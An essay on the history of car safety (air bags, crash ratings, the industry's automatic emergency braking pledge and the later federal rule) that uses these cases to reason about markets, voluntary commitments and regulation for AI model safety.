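Chrysler succeeded with air bags about a decade after GM gave up. In 1988 it began fitting driver's air bags as standard on six of its car lines (Automotive Fleet, 1988). By February 1990 it was advertising itself as the only American carmaker with driver's air bags standard in all its 1990 cars (Stars and Stripes, 1990). Ford responded by promising air bags for both front seats by the mid-1990s, and Volvo credited its safety advertising for higher US sales. The Daily Tar Heel (1991) described Chrysler as the most financially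 troubled American carmaker and the most aggressive in advertising safety. Chrysler's chairman, Lee Iacocca, had joined Henry Ford II in 1970 to ask President Nixon for relief from the rules on air bags and automatic belts.

Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, argue that the market was working well. In their analysis, carmakers offered air bags because buyers would pay for them, and buyers became more willing to pay as they heard from friends and the news how air bags had performed in real crashes. On this view, GM had offered air bags too early, before buyers had much evidence of how well they worked.

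However, a federal rule was taking effect at the same time. By the 1990 model year, every new car had to have either air bags or automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant as the door closes. Many people found those belts awkward, which made air bags more appealing. Buyers in 1990 were choosing between two safety devices, while GM's customers in 1974 could choose to have neither. The air bag's success is therefore stronger evidence for competition above a legal minimum than for competition alone.

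Buyers also need many examples to learn from experience. Cars crash every day, so within a few years many Americans had heard of someone whose air bag had worked. If a safeguard on an AI model prevents a biological attack, customers will probably never hear about it, and nobody wants them to learn the safeguard's value from an attack that succeeds.

### What crash ratings did to sales

Ratings give buyers some of that experience without the wait. A rater crashes new cars under the same conditions, measures the forces on the dummies and the damage to the cabin, and publishes a grade. NHTSA awards up to five stars based on front and side crash tests and rollover resistance. IIHS rates a car's performance in each of its crash tests as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives its Top Safety Pick award to cars that do well enough across the tests. Buyers can then compare cars quickly without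 knowing anything about engineering.

In May 2013, IIHS published small SUVs' results in a new test that crashes only the front corner of a vehicle. The Subaru Forester earned the top award, while the Jeep Patriot was one of five models rated poor. According to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, dealers then reported a 14% rise in Forester sales and an 11% rise across all Subaru models. The Patriot's sales fell by 2%, which IIHS calls essentially flat. These are dealers' reports from a short period, and IIHS, which collected them, also promotes the idea that ratings matter. If the pattern is real, firms may be able to increase sales by competing on safety, but poor ratings might not do much to reduce sales of the worst performers.

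*Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) has stronger evidence. IIHS changes its award criteria almost every year, so the same test results can earn the award in one year and miss it in another. In 2018, for instance, the award required at least an "acceptable" result in a test that had not counted in 2017. Duong and Scott used new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019 and held each car's results on eight tests constant to isolate the effect of the award itself. Simply comparing award winners with other cars would mislead, because safer cars may also be better made or better looking. The award raised demand for a model by about 11%, which would take a typical model from 0.6% of the market to about 0.66%.

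Some of that increase comes from advertising, since carmakers and dealers promote the awards they win. The study also provides little evidence about price, because IIHS announces the awards after carmakers have published their list prices. Still, an 11% increase in sales is a good reason to pursue an award. In a 2010 poll that IIHS cites, 86% of drivers called safety a very important consideration in buying a car. The poll and the Texas sales measure different things, but the sales suggest that buyers do prefer safer cars, though less strongly than the poll answers imply.

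Because the award affects sales even when the test results stay the same, carmakers have an incentive to satisfy its criteria, whatever they are. IIHS says its ratings have prompted makers to improve their designs, and cars do seem to follow the tests. IIHS introduced a tougher test of automatic braking in 2025 (IIHS, 2026), and F&I and Showroom reports that more than 77% of the 2026 models tested already earned one of the top two grades. Some of that progress may have begun before the test existed, so the results don't prove that makers designed for the test.

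A rater can at least keep raising its requirements. For 2026, IIHS gives its awards only to cars whose qualifying crash-prevention system is standard equipment. A maker can no longer win by selling that system as an optional extra, so the award pushes firms to give every buyer of the model the same protection.

It is harder to tell how much the awards reflect safety on the road. Duong and Scott estimate that a Top Safety Pick lowers the risk of a death in a two-car collision by 0.18 percentage points. The reduction cannot be that large, because the average risk in their data is only 0.11%, though a Top Safety Pick may still lower the risk.

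### Safety for the buyer at someone else's expense

Case A assumed that a safeguard visible to buyers harms nobody else. Vehicle weight is a counterexample, because a heavier car protects its occupants but endangers the people it hits.

Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, measured the danger heavy vehicles pose to others. They used police records of 4.8 million collisions in eight states, where the chance of a fatality was 0.19%, according to NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*. The records included vehicle identification numbers, which Slate explained were used to find each vehicle's model and weight. People who choose heavy cars may drive differently, so comparing the death rates of heavy and light cars would be misleading. But drivers don't choose whom they collide with, so Anderson and Auffhammer held the weight of a person's own vehicle constant and compared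 what happened when vehicles of different weights hit it.

Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the chance of a fatality by 47%, from about 19 in 10,000 collisions to 28. The published version, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), used three methods and found increases of 40 to 50%. It estimated that accidents cost people other than the driver responsible a total of $136 billion a year, equivalent to a tax of $0.97 per gallon of petrol. The two economists wrote in the magazine ACCESS that the Honda Civic had gained about 1,000 pounds since 1981.

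They also found that added weight protects the heavier vehicle's occupants about as much as it endangers everyone else, which makes it a "zero sum game" for safety. Each buyer has a reason to choose a heavier car whatever other people drive, but if they all do, nobody ends up much safer. Duong and Scott, using cars from model years 2015 to 2019, estimated the increase in risk at 31% per 1,000 pounds. They suggest that newer data and safer cars may explain the smaller figure.

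Crash ratings don't account for vehicle weight, which makes them less accurate as a guide to personal survival. A car that hits a fixed barrier experiences roughly what it would in a collision with a car of its own weight, and NHTSA warns buyers to compare scores only between vehicles of the same class within 250 pounds of each other. Duong and Scott estimate that if the award also counted weight, buyers would add 7 pounds to their own vehicle for every 100 pounds that the average vehicle on the road gained. The change would give buyers better information, but they estimate that it would also immediately impose costs of up to $215 million in additional traffic deaths.

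A rating of AI models could have the same flaw. If it scored only what customers want for themselves, such as accurate answers and few refusals, a lab could raise its ranking by removing a safeguard that protects other people.

### What AI users want and what they pay for

Reliability should be the easiest kind of AI safety to sell, because a wrong answer hurts the customer. Consumers say they would pay for it, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers will pay up for more accurate AI responses*. But customers cannot always judge how reliable a product is. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain by a company that sells security software, found that 42.4% of users feel uncertain because they can't tell whether an answer is accurate. More than a third rarely or never check answers that sound confident.

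Experiments with real money give a better measure than surveys. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the use of an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded. The experimenters then drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and did the task. Because the bid determines whether a person buys but not the price, participants gain nothing by bidding more or less than they think the tool is worth. The method works well for measuring the value of reliability, but it shows only what a tool is worth to the person using it.

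In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Each chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option of choosing neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether company staff might read the user's conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. From these choices, Zou estimated that respondents would pay $11.20 more a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to avoid training on their conversations. For highly sensitive tasks, the estimate for avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

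These are large sums for a monthly subscription, but the plans were hypothetical. When Zou asked about real behaviour, only 18% of users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, though more than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations. The concern may still be real, because users can protect themselves in other ways, such as deleting their history. About 60% also did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and people are unlikely to pay to avoid something they don't know about. Those who did know used more protective tools.

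*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) removed that uncertainty by offering participants a label that guaranteed their data would not leak. On average, they bid close to the label's theoretical value. The experimenters note that many real privacy labels could not give such a strong signal. Like the history of air bags, the result suggests that people will pay for protection once they believe in it.

Being more trusted is not enough to make an assistant more widely used. Among Zou's respondents who ranked both assistants, 59% trusted Anthropic's Claude more than OpenAI's ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for 7%. The survey covers business customers only indirectly. Employers or schools provide 72% of the paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot, and a company that could be sued over a leak may value safety differently from its staff.

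There seem to be no sales figures or choice experiments on whether customers prefer, or pay more for, a model with stronger protection against catastrophic misuse, such as building a biological weapon. An experiment like Zou's could include this protection as another feature of the plans, to help show whether Case A applies to it. For now, the closest evidence is opinion polls.

Those polls find broad support for strict controls. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 82% think companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. The poll asked people to agree or disagree with statements, a format that tends to inflate agreement. Most people may also rarely think about the danger. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust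 Report 2026* (2026), fewer people were concerned about threats to human civilisation than about misinformation, lost jobs or data privacy.

Worry has not stopped people from using AI. Morning Consult found that trust in the AI industry fell after October 2025 while use kept rising. In a survey by JUST Capital, a nonprofit that studies what the public expects of companies, 78% of Americans who use AI every day and 72% of all Americans supported pausing or slowing its development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully.

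When the harm falls on third parties, people can sincerely want safeguards as voters that they would not pay for as customers. A customer who switches to a safer model may give up some convenience, and the switch does almost nothing to prevent an attack, because the attacker can use a different model. A rule that binds every company would reduce the danger without relying on customers' choices. When Gallup asked Americans who should write the safety rules for AI, 54% chose the government, 53% wanted companies to write a shared set together, and 16% would let each company write its own.

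## How carmakers kept their voluntary safety commitments

Carmakers have agreed on shared safety rules among themselves several times, and their pledge on automatic emergency braking is the best documented. All twenty carmakers kept it, but their yearly reports show which ones waited until the last moment and how much they could leave out under the pledge's wording.

### What the twenty makers promised

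In September 2015, ten carmakers backed the idea of making automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard. Ten more had joined by March 2016, when IIHS and NHTSA announced the terms. The twenty carmakers, which together accounted for more than 99% of the US market, promised to make AEB standard on "virtually all" new cars and light trucks by September 2022. That deadline applied to vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds, including passengers and cargo. Vehicles rated between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds had until September 2025.

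In practice, "virtually all" meant 95% of the vehicles each maker built for the US market in a production year (September to August). The first deadline applied to the production year that ended in August 2023.

The performance test was modest. Each system needed a collision warning that met some of NHTSA's timing requirements, and brakes that cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of IIHS's two track tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car that approached the target at 25 mph and hit it at 15 mph therefore passed. A car has only about a third as much energy at 15 mph as at 25, so the people inside are much less likely to get hurt in the crash.

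The pledge did not require the brakes to detect pedestrians, work in the dark or prevent crashes at highway speeds. Makers could also leave cars with manual gearboxes out of their figures until the production year beginning in September 2024. Subaru used this exemption. Its 2021 models had AEB as standard with an automatic gearbox, but buyers who chose a manual could not get it.

IIHS explained in 2016 that cars with this level of braking were already avoiding crashes on real roads, and that the pledge should not impede better systems. The low standard probably also helped persuade carmakers to sign, since several had AEB on hardly any of their cars.

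### Who moved first and who waited

In the first yearly report, NHTSA counted four carmakers that had made AEB standard on more than half of their 2017 vehicles. Audi and BMW had also put it on more than half of theirs, but not as standard equipment. The table below includes every light vehicle with a system that met the pledge's terms, whether standard or optional.

| Production year ending in August | Makers that had reached 95% | Makers below 50% | Lowest share |
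|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | 14 | 0% (Jaguar Land Rover, Porsche) |
| 2018 | 2 | 10 | 0% (Jaguar Land Rover) |
| 2019 | 4 | 5 | 0% (Jaguar Land Rover) |
| 2020 | 10 | 5 | 0% (Jaguar Land Rover) |
| 2021 | 12 | 1 | 43% (Stellantis) |
| 2022 | 15 | 0 | 70% (Porsche) |
| 2023 | 20 | 0 | above 95% |

Expensive brands led at first. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB) to more than 95% of their vehicles from the start, and Audi and Volvo reached that level in 2019. But Toyota equipped the most vehicles. It fitted AEB to 2.2 million of the 2.5 million vehicles it built in the 2018 production year, four years before the deadline, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*.

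Other large makers moved later but quickly. IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019) reports that Hyundai went from 18% to 78% in a single year and Ford from 6% to 65%. Such jumps are possible because making an option standard adds it to every car in a model line at once.

| Share of light vehicles with AEB (%) | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
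|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Ford | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| General Motors | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Fiat Chrysler (Stellantis from 2021) | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| Mitsubishi | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |

Fiat Chrysler is the clearest case of a carmaker that waited. In the 2020 production year it put automatic emergency braking (AEB) on 14% of its light vehicles, while Toyota put it on 97%. Both had signed the same pledge, and neither had broken it, because it set no interim targets. After a merger turned Fiat Chrysler into Stellantis, the share rose to 43% in 2021 and 96% in 2022. By then millions of its customers had bought cars without AEB.

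The laggards faced some public pressure. David Friedman of Consumer Reports said in 2019 that General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Mitsubishi and Jaguar Land Rover were "letting their customers down", and that further delay would show the need for a mandatory standard. A year later, in IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), Friedman singled out Fiat Chrysler and asked it to explain how it would catch up. The company's big increases came in the next two years. It may have been responding to the criticism, but the deadline was also getting close, and it's impossible to tell from the yearly figures how much each contributed.

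Some of the low figures are misleading. Jaguar Land Rover reported zero for 2020, yet Consumer Reports found AEB standard on all its 2021 models. The company had not reported that its systems met the pledge's terms. In the first report, every Volvo had low-speed automatic brakes, but only 68% counted because the rest lacked the required warning.

### How far to trust the reports

The carmakers supplied these figures themselves, but exaggerating would have been risky because IIHS was also testing many of the same cars for its ratings. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reports that most makers' standard systems earned the top grade in the original track test, one grade above what the pledge required.

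The reports are weaker evidence on whether makers stayed above 95%. A maker could stop reporting once it reached the target, and BMW and Tesla sent nothing in 2022, so a drop in their shares could have gone unnoticed. Honda did report that year, and its share had fallen from 96% to 93% because of supply problems. Maserati's share had fallen further, from 69% in 2019 to 48% in 2020, before it met the target.

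The figures also describe cars as they left the factory. A system can be installed but switched off, as it was on some Teslas for part of 2017.

### The second deadline and the heavier trucks

The deadline for heavier vehicles applied to only five makers, because the other fifteen sell no vehicles in that class in the United States. The class includes the Ford F-250 pickup and the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500 van. AEB on vehicles this heavy is especially valuable to people outside them.

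Carmakers were slow to add automatic emergency braking to their heavier vehicles. In 2020 Ford had it on 62% of them, Fiat Chrysler on 11%, Nissan on 9%, and Mercedes-Benz and General Motors on none. By 2023, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had reached 100%, Ford 78%, Stellantis 47% and General Motors 6%.

Even so, General Motors had already met the 2025 target. The pledge was for 95% of a maker's vehicles up to 10,000 pounds to have AEB, with no separate target for the heavier ones. A maker that sells many cars and few heavy pickups could therefore meet the target with AEB on almost none of the pickups. General Motors had AEB on 98% of its lighter vehicles in 2023, so its heavier ones can have made up at most about 4% of the total if the overall share was above 95%.

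In December 2026, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced that Stellantis, the last of the five, had put AEB on all its heavier vehicles in the year to August 2026. Every maker had therefore kept the second promise as well, and Stellantis had exceeded it. IIHS gives no final figure for the share of Ford's or General Motors' heavier vehicles with AEB.

Some heavier General Motors vehicles still seem to lack automatic brakes. When IIHS (2026) tested cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups that autumn, the Chevrolet Express 2500 and GMC Savana 2500 earned the lowest grade because they had no automatic brakes, only an optional warning system. Both vans appear to belong to the class that the second deadline covered.

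Having AEB did not guarantee good performance either. The Ford Transit T250 and Ram ProMaster 2500 vans had it and still earned the lowest grade in the test with other vehicles, which is much harder than the pledge's test and includes a motorcycle as a target. The Sprinter 2500 earned the highest grade, so a good system for a work van was possible.

### How many crashes the brakes prevented

Even if every firm keeps a safety pledge, it does little good if the feature doesn't work. The largest study of automatic emergency braking (AEB) is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles, and the nonprofit MITRE, which runs the partnership, matched those records to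 police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states.

Police reports do not record how much people drive, so PARTS could not calculate crash rates from them directly. Instead, it compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind. A car's own AEB should not affect how often other drivers run into it, so the number of times a group of cars is hit from behind roughly indicates how much time those cars spend in traffic. If cars without AEB hit the vehicle in front 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with AEB do so 51 times, then AEB would have cut crashes into the vehicle in front by 49%.

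The 49% cut was the actual result, after adjusting for factors such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the type of vehicle. Every car with AEB in the study also had a collision warning, so the 49% is the effect of the two together. IIHS found a similar effect in its own research, and it attributes a cut of more than a quarter to the warning alone.

The method could overstate AEB's benefit if cars with AEB brake harder than the drivers behind them expect and so get hit more often. The partnership checked for this using vehicles' actual mileage. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports a reduction of 50% with the mileage method and 48% with the usual one, so the flaw seems to matter little.

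A follow-up on injuries, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), used the same data:

| Type of crash | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All front-to-rear crashes | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
| Front-to-rear, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| Front-to-rear, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |

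The figure for serious and fatal crashes is the lowest of the three, perhaps because many of them happen at speeds the brakes can't handle well, but the effect is still very large for one piece of equipment. FI Magazine's *Automatic brakes cut crashes studies say* describes an IIHS study of police reports from 25 states, which found that AEB also cut pickups' rate of rear-end crashes by 43%.

Pedestrians have gained much less. Systems that detect them reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by about 9%. The estimated reduction for serious and fatal injuries was 10%, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Stopping for someone who steps into the road is harder than stopping for a car, and IIHS found in 2022 that most such systems worked badly in the dark, when most fatal pedestrian crashes happen. The high share of cars with pedestrian detection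 may therefore make people outside vehicles seem better protected than they are.

Automatic emergency braking also improved while the pledge's test stayed the same. PARTS found that it reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in model years 2021 to 2023. The pledge cannot explain the improvement, because the older systems already passed its test. Competition and tougher ratings are more likely causes. This fits Ronnen's prediction that firms can share a minimum standard and still compete above it.

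The public can see which carmakers installed AEB, but cannot use these findings to compare how well each brand's system prevents crashes. PARTS publishes only pooled results, and requires at least three makers in each vehicle segment to keep the makers anonymous. Every member, including the carmakers, must also agree to its decisions. Without these rules, carmakers might not share their data at all.

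### Would the brakes have come anyway?

AEB was already spreading when carmakers signed the pledge, so the pledge deserves credit only for its effect beyond that trend. In 2016, IIHS estimated that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025, based on NHTSA's view that a pledge would make AEB standard three years sooner than a rule could. IIHS later raised its estimate to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries.

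These numbers are small beside the total effect of AEB. In the PARTS data, cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 115,223 times. If AEB prevented 49% of such crashes, there would have been about 226,000 without it, so it prevented roughly 110,000 in 16 states. IIHS's estimate for the pledge is less than half that, even though it covers the whole country and about two more years. The methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that much of the benefit would have come without the pledge.

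Features outside the pledge offer another check. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) gives the share of vehicles with each feature, from makers with about 80% of the market:

| Feature | Model year 2015 | Model year 2018 | Model year 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB (in the pledge) | 4% | 39% | 94% |
| Lane departure warning | 13% | 48% | 92% |
| Automatic high beams | 8% | 42% | 90% |
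| Lane keeping assistance | 1% | 37% | 86% |
| Blind spot warning | 25% | 44% | 73% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 5% | 36% | 68% |

PARTS calls the pledge "instrumental" in the quick rise of AEB. The table only partly supports this, because lane departure warnings and automatic high beams spread almost as widely without a pledge. One explanation is that these features can use the same forward camera as AEB, so adding them would have cost little once the pledge had put a camera in nearly every car. If so, the pledge contributed to their growth too.

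Blind spot warning is a better comparison because it needs side and rear sensors. It was far more common than AEB in 2015, but 21 percentage points less common by 2023. If AEB had spread the same way, roughly a quarter of new cars might still have lacked it. This is a guess based on one feature, and AEB may simply have been more popular with buyers or insurers.

The pledge probably made the most difference for cars that would otherwise have been the last to get AEB. Toyota was so far ahead of the deadline that it may well have acted for its own reasons. But in the last two years, the share of vehicles with AEB rose from 58% to 98% at General Motors and from 59% to 96% at Porsche, which looks much more like a response to the deadline. Congress ordered a federal AEB rule in late 2021, but that is a less likely cause of the increase because the rule had no text yet and compliance was years away.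 Without the pledge, the carmakers that waited would have had less reason to put AEB on their cheaper models, whose buyers were the least likely to pay extra for it.

The federal rule will not apply until 2029 at the earliest, so the pledge brought basic AEB to nearly all new cars at least six years before the law will require a better version. NHTSA might have moved faster without a pledge to point to, in which case the real gain was smaller.

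### Three other promises

Carmakers' other joint promises did not all turn out like this one. In December 2003, makers selling in the United States agreed to make SUVs and pickups less dangerous to people in ordinary cars. Many light trucks had a stiff front structure so high that it rode over a car's bumper and frame in a crash. The makers promised that by September 2009 all their light trucks would have this structure, or a second one below it, low enough to meet a car's. They also promised better head protection in side crashes, which in practice usually meant side air bags.

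The makers met the deadline, and car occupants became safer in collisions with SUVs. IIHS researchers later found that SUVs built around 1990 had been more than twice as likely as cars to kill the driver of the other vehicle. By 2013 to 2016, they were only 28% more likely. Pickups remained about two and a half times as deadly as cars. The commitment doesn't explain all of the SUVs' improvement, because many had also become lighter and were built more like cars.

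This case matters because the benefit went mostly to outsiders. In the two-lab example, firms had no reason to want a baseline when outsiders bore all the damage (Case C), yet here the makers agreed to one and kept it. Few people choose a truck for the height of its frame, so buyers gave up little that they would notice. NHTSA's head had also publicly criticised SUV safety that year, so the makers had reason to fear a rule. The pledge therefore supports the narrower claim that firms will protect outsiders when doing so requires little sacrifice and a regulator is watching.

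In September 2019, twenty carmakers promised to fit reminders to check the back seat on essentially all their cars by model year 2025, to stop parents from leaving small children in hot cars. The reminder had to include a sound and a visible message after the driver switches off the engine. Carmakers did not have to fit a sensor that can detect a child, which safety campaigners wanted. A simple system uses the rear doors to infer whether someone might have put something in the back, and it shows the same message for a child or a bag. Drivers who see it every day for their shopping may stop noticing it, so a carmaker can keep this promise in full without preventing many deaths.

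The European carmakers' association, ACEA, made a more demanding promise in 1998. It told the European Commission that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter below the 1995 level of roughly 186. Japanese and Korean makers made similar promises for 2009. In 2008 the average new car in the European Union emitted about 154 grams, so the industry had made only about 70% of the promised cut.

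The target applied to the association as a whole, so a carmaker that missed it by a wide margin broke no promise of its own, and one that spent heavily on cleaner engines would have shared the credit with rivals that did not. Buyers were also choosing larger and more powerful cars, which offset part of the progress.

The European Union replaced carmakers' voluntary promise on emissions with a law in 2009. Each maker got its own target, based on the weight of its cars. If it missed the target, it had to pay a fine for every gram over, multiplied by the number of cars it sold. The law required an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2015, and the official figure that year was about 120. The fines made companies improve their official figures, but part of the improvement was illusory. Companies exploited the test, and the gap between test results and emissions on the road grew over the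 same period.

### What the kept promises had in common

Four promises are too few to prove which features matter, especially since the successful ones share several. Still, the AEB pledge and the carbon dioxide promise both had a numerical target, a deadline and a government that could legislate if the industry failed. Only the AEB pledge succeeded, so the threat of a law was evidently not enough by itself.

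One difference is that each carmaker made its own AEB promise, and a public table showed its progress. When Fiat Chrysler stood at 14%, Consumer Reports could criticise it by name. Critics couldn't single out one European carmaker for missing the target there, because the target was an average across all of them.

A second difference is how much each commitment conflicted with selling cars. By 2016 AEB worked, several makers already sold it in large numbers, and buyers liked it, so a firm that signed the pledge was promising to do sooner what it would probably have done eventually. To meet the carbon dioxide target, makers had to sell different cars from the ones their customers were choosing. The compatibility promise protected people other than the buyer, but it was still like the AEB pledge in this respect because a lower frame did not make a truck harder to sell.

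The near-complete membership probably helped as well. With 99% of the market signed up, no maker had to fear that a rival outside the pledge would save money by never fitting AEB. Members could still save money by delaying it for a few years, and some did. Yearly targets would have prevented much of that delay. A separate target for heavier vehicles would have stopped General Motors from meeting the 2025 goal with AEB on only 6% of those vehicles.

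The test for automatic emergency braking came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), so carmakers could not easily dispute later what counted as success, and IIHS could check many of their systems during its normal work. The back-seat promise required only that a message appear, so a carmaker could meet it with a system that did little.

However, firms choose which promises to sign, and they are likely to choose ones they expect to keep. The twenty makers agreed to a test that a car could pass even if it crashed, and the industry has petitioned against parts of the much stricter federal rule. If NHTSA and IIHS had asked for the federal rule's level of performance in 2016, far fewer makers would probably have signed.

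## What binding car safety rules achieved by comparison

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, the AEB rule that NHTSA issued in May 2024, covers vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, as the pledge does. The two differ most in what counts as a pass. A car could meet the pledge by slowing down before it hit the target, but under Standard 127 it must not touch the target. UN Regulation 152, an international standard that the European Union has made compulsory, falls between the two.

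| | 2016 pledge | Standard 127 | European requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | No contact at up to 50 mph, or 62 mph if the driver also brakes | No contact at up to about 25 mph, and a set cut in speed at up to 37 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | No contact at up to 40 mph | No contact at lower speeds, a slower impact at higher ones |
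| Tests in the dark | None | With pedestrians | None |
| Top speed at which the brakes must act | 25 mph | 90 mph for vehicles, 45 mph for pedestrians | 37 mph |
| Share of new vehicles | 95% of each maker's | All | All |
| Deadline | September 2022, or September 2025 for heavier vehicles | September 2029, with a proposal for 2031 | July 2022 for new designs and July 2024 for all new cars; two years later for pedestrians |
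| Penalty | None | Recall and fines | No approval for sale |

Fines for breaking a US safety standard might not deter a large carmaker. eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* sets a maximum of $27,874 per vehicle, but caps the total for a related series of violations at about $139 million, which a manufacturer reaches after about 5,000 vehicles. For a company that builds 2.5 million vehicles a year for the US market, as Toyota has done, the cap works out at about $56 per vehicle. The stronger deterrent is that the law bans the sale of cars that fail the standard and makes the manufacturer fix the ones it has already sold.

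NHTSA went beyond the pledge mainly because the pledge's tests stopped at 25 mph. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register, the vast majority of deaths, injuries and damage happen above that speed, and 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million, or less than $25 for each new vehicle. If injuries are counted as fractions of a life, the rule would cost $550,000 to $680,000 per life saved, far below the $11.6 million at which the Department of Transportation values a life.

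IIHS originally estimated that the pledge would prevent 12,000 injuries over three years. NHTSA's estimate for the rule is several times higher, but comparing the two is unfair to the pledge because IIHS counted only the first few years, when new cars were just starting to replace old ones, while NHTSA counted benefits over the vehicles' whole lives. According to NHTSA's figures, about 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 already had some form of AEB, so nearly all of the rule's benefit has to come from making the brakes work better.

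### The dispute over "no contact"

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, supports automatic emergency braking but objects to the no-contact test. In 2024 it asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 6 mph and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. NHTSA refused both requests.

Both sides cite the same 2023 tests, in which NHTSA ran six new vehicles through its proposed course. The Toyota Corolla Hybrid did best. It avoided a stopped car at every speed up to 50 mph and avoided the pedestrian dummy in every test, even in the dark. In the hardest test, the Corolla followed 12 metres behind another car at 50 mph, and the car in front braked hard. The Corolla hit it in three of five runs, at about 2 to 3 mph.

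In its reply to the industry's petitions, also in the Federal Register, NHTSA treats this as proof that a car priced below the market average can meet the standard. The Alliance had argued in its petition that one car passing some of the time does not show that the requirement is practicable. The Corolla's results give that argument some support, because a single touch is a failure under the rule. But the Corolla would have passed that test with the tolerance the industry wanted, so the dispute over the best car is about a bump at walking pace. Other cars were much further from passing. The Nissan Pathfinder, approaching a stopped car at 37 mph, hit it at about 22 mph.

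NHTSA did not need to show that the whole fleet was ready, because the 1966 law that governs it allows "technology-forcing" standards, which require makers to develop systems they do not yet have. It also had evidence of fast progress from IIHS, which had found that the share of vehicles avoiding a stopped car in every test run at 43 mph rose from 10% in model year 2023 to 56% in model year 2024.

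The industry's safety objection deserves more weight than its complaint about difficulty. A system that brakes early and hard enough to avoid every collision may also brake when nothing is there, and the driver behind may not stop in time. Standard 127 has two tests for false braking, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked vehicles, but these can't cover everything that might trigger it on a real road.

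On January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the rule. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), the Alliance called for Europe's standard instead and noted that automakers had kept their 2016 pledge. Consumer Reports called the lawsuit "profoundly disappointing" in *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*. A week after the filing, NHTSA said it was reconsidering the rule, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025).

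The court has not ruled on the merits. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request, where it remained in April 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed the two-year extension, with 60 days for public comment. The 2029 deadline remains the law until the agency finalizes the extension. NHTSA has also asked for data on false braking and on whether the standard is practicable, so it may change the tests as well as the date. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wants the tests left alone, and finds it odd to delay the rule while the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

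NHTSA's administrator justified the extension by saying that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. If so, the $354 million estimate may be too low, because it assumed that most cars would need only better software. But carmakers have had little reason to hurry since early 2025, when it became likely that the government would relax the rule. Either could explain the poor results of the 2025 models.

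### Did the pledge save three years?

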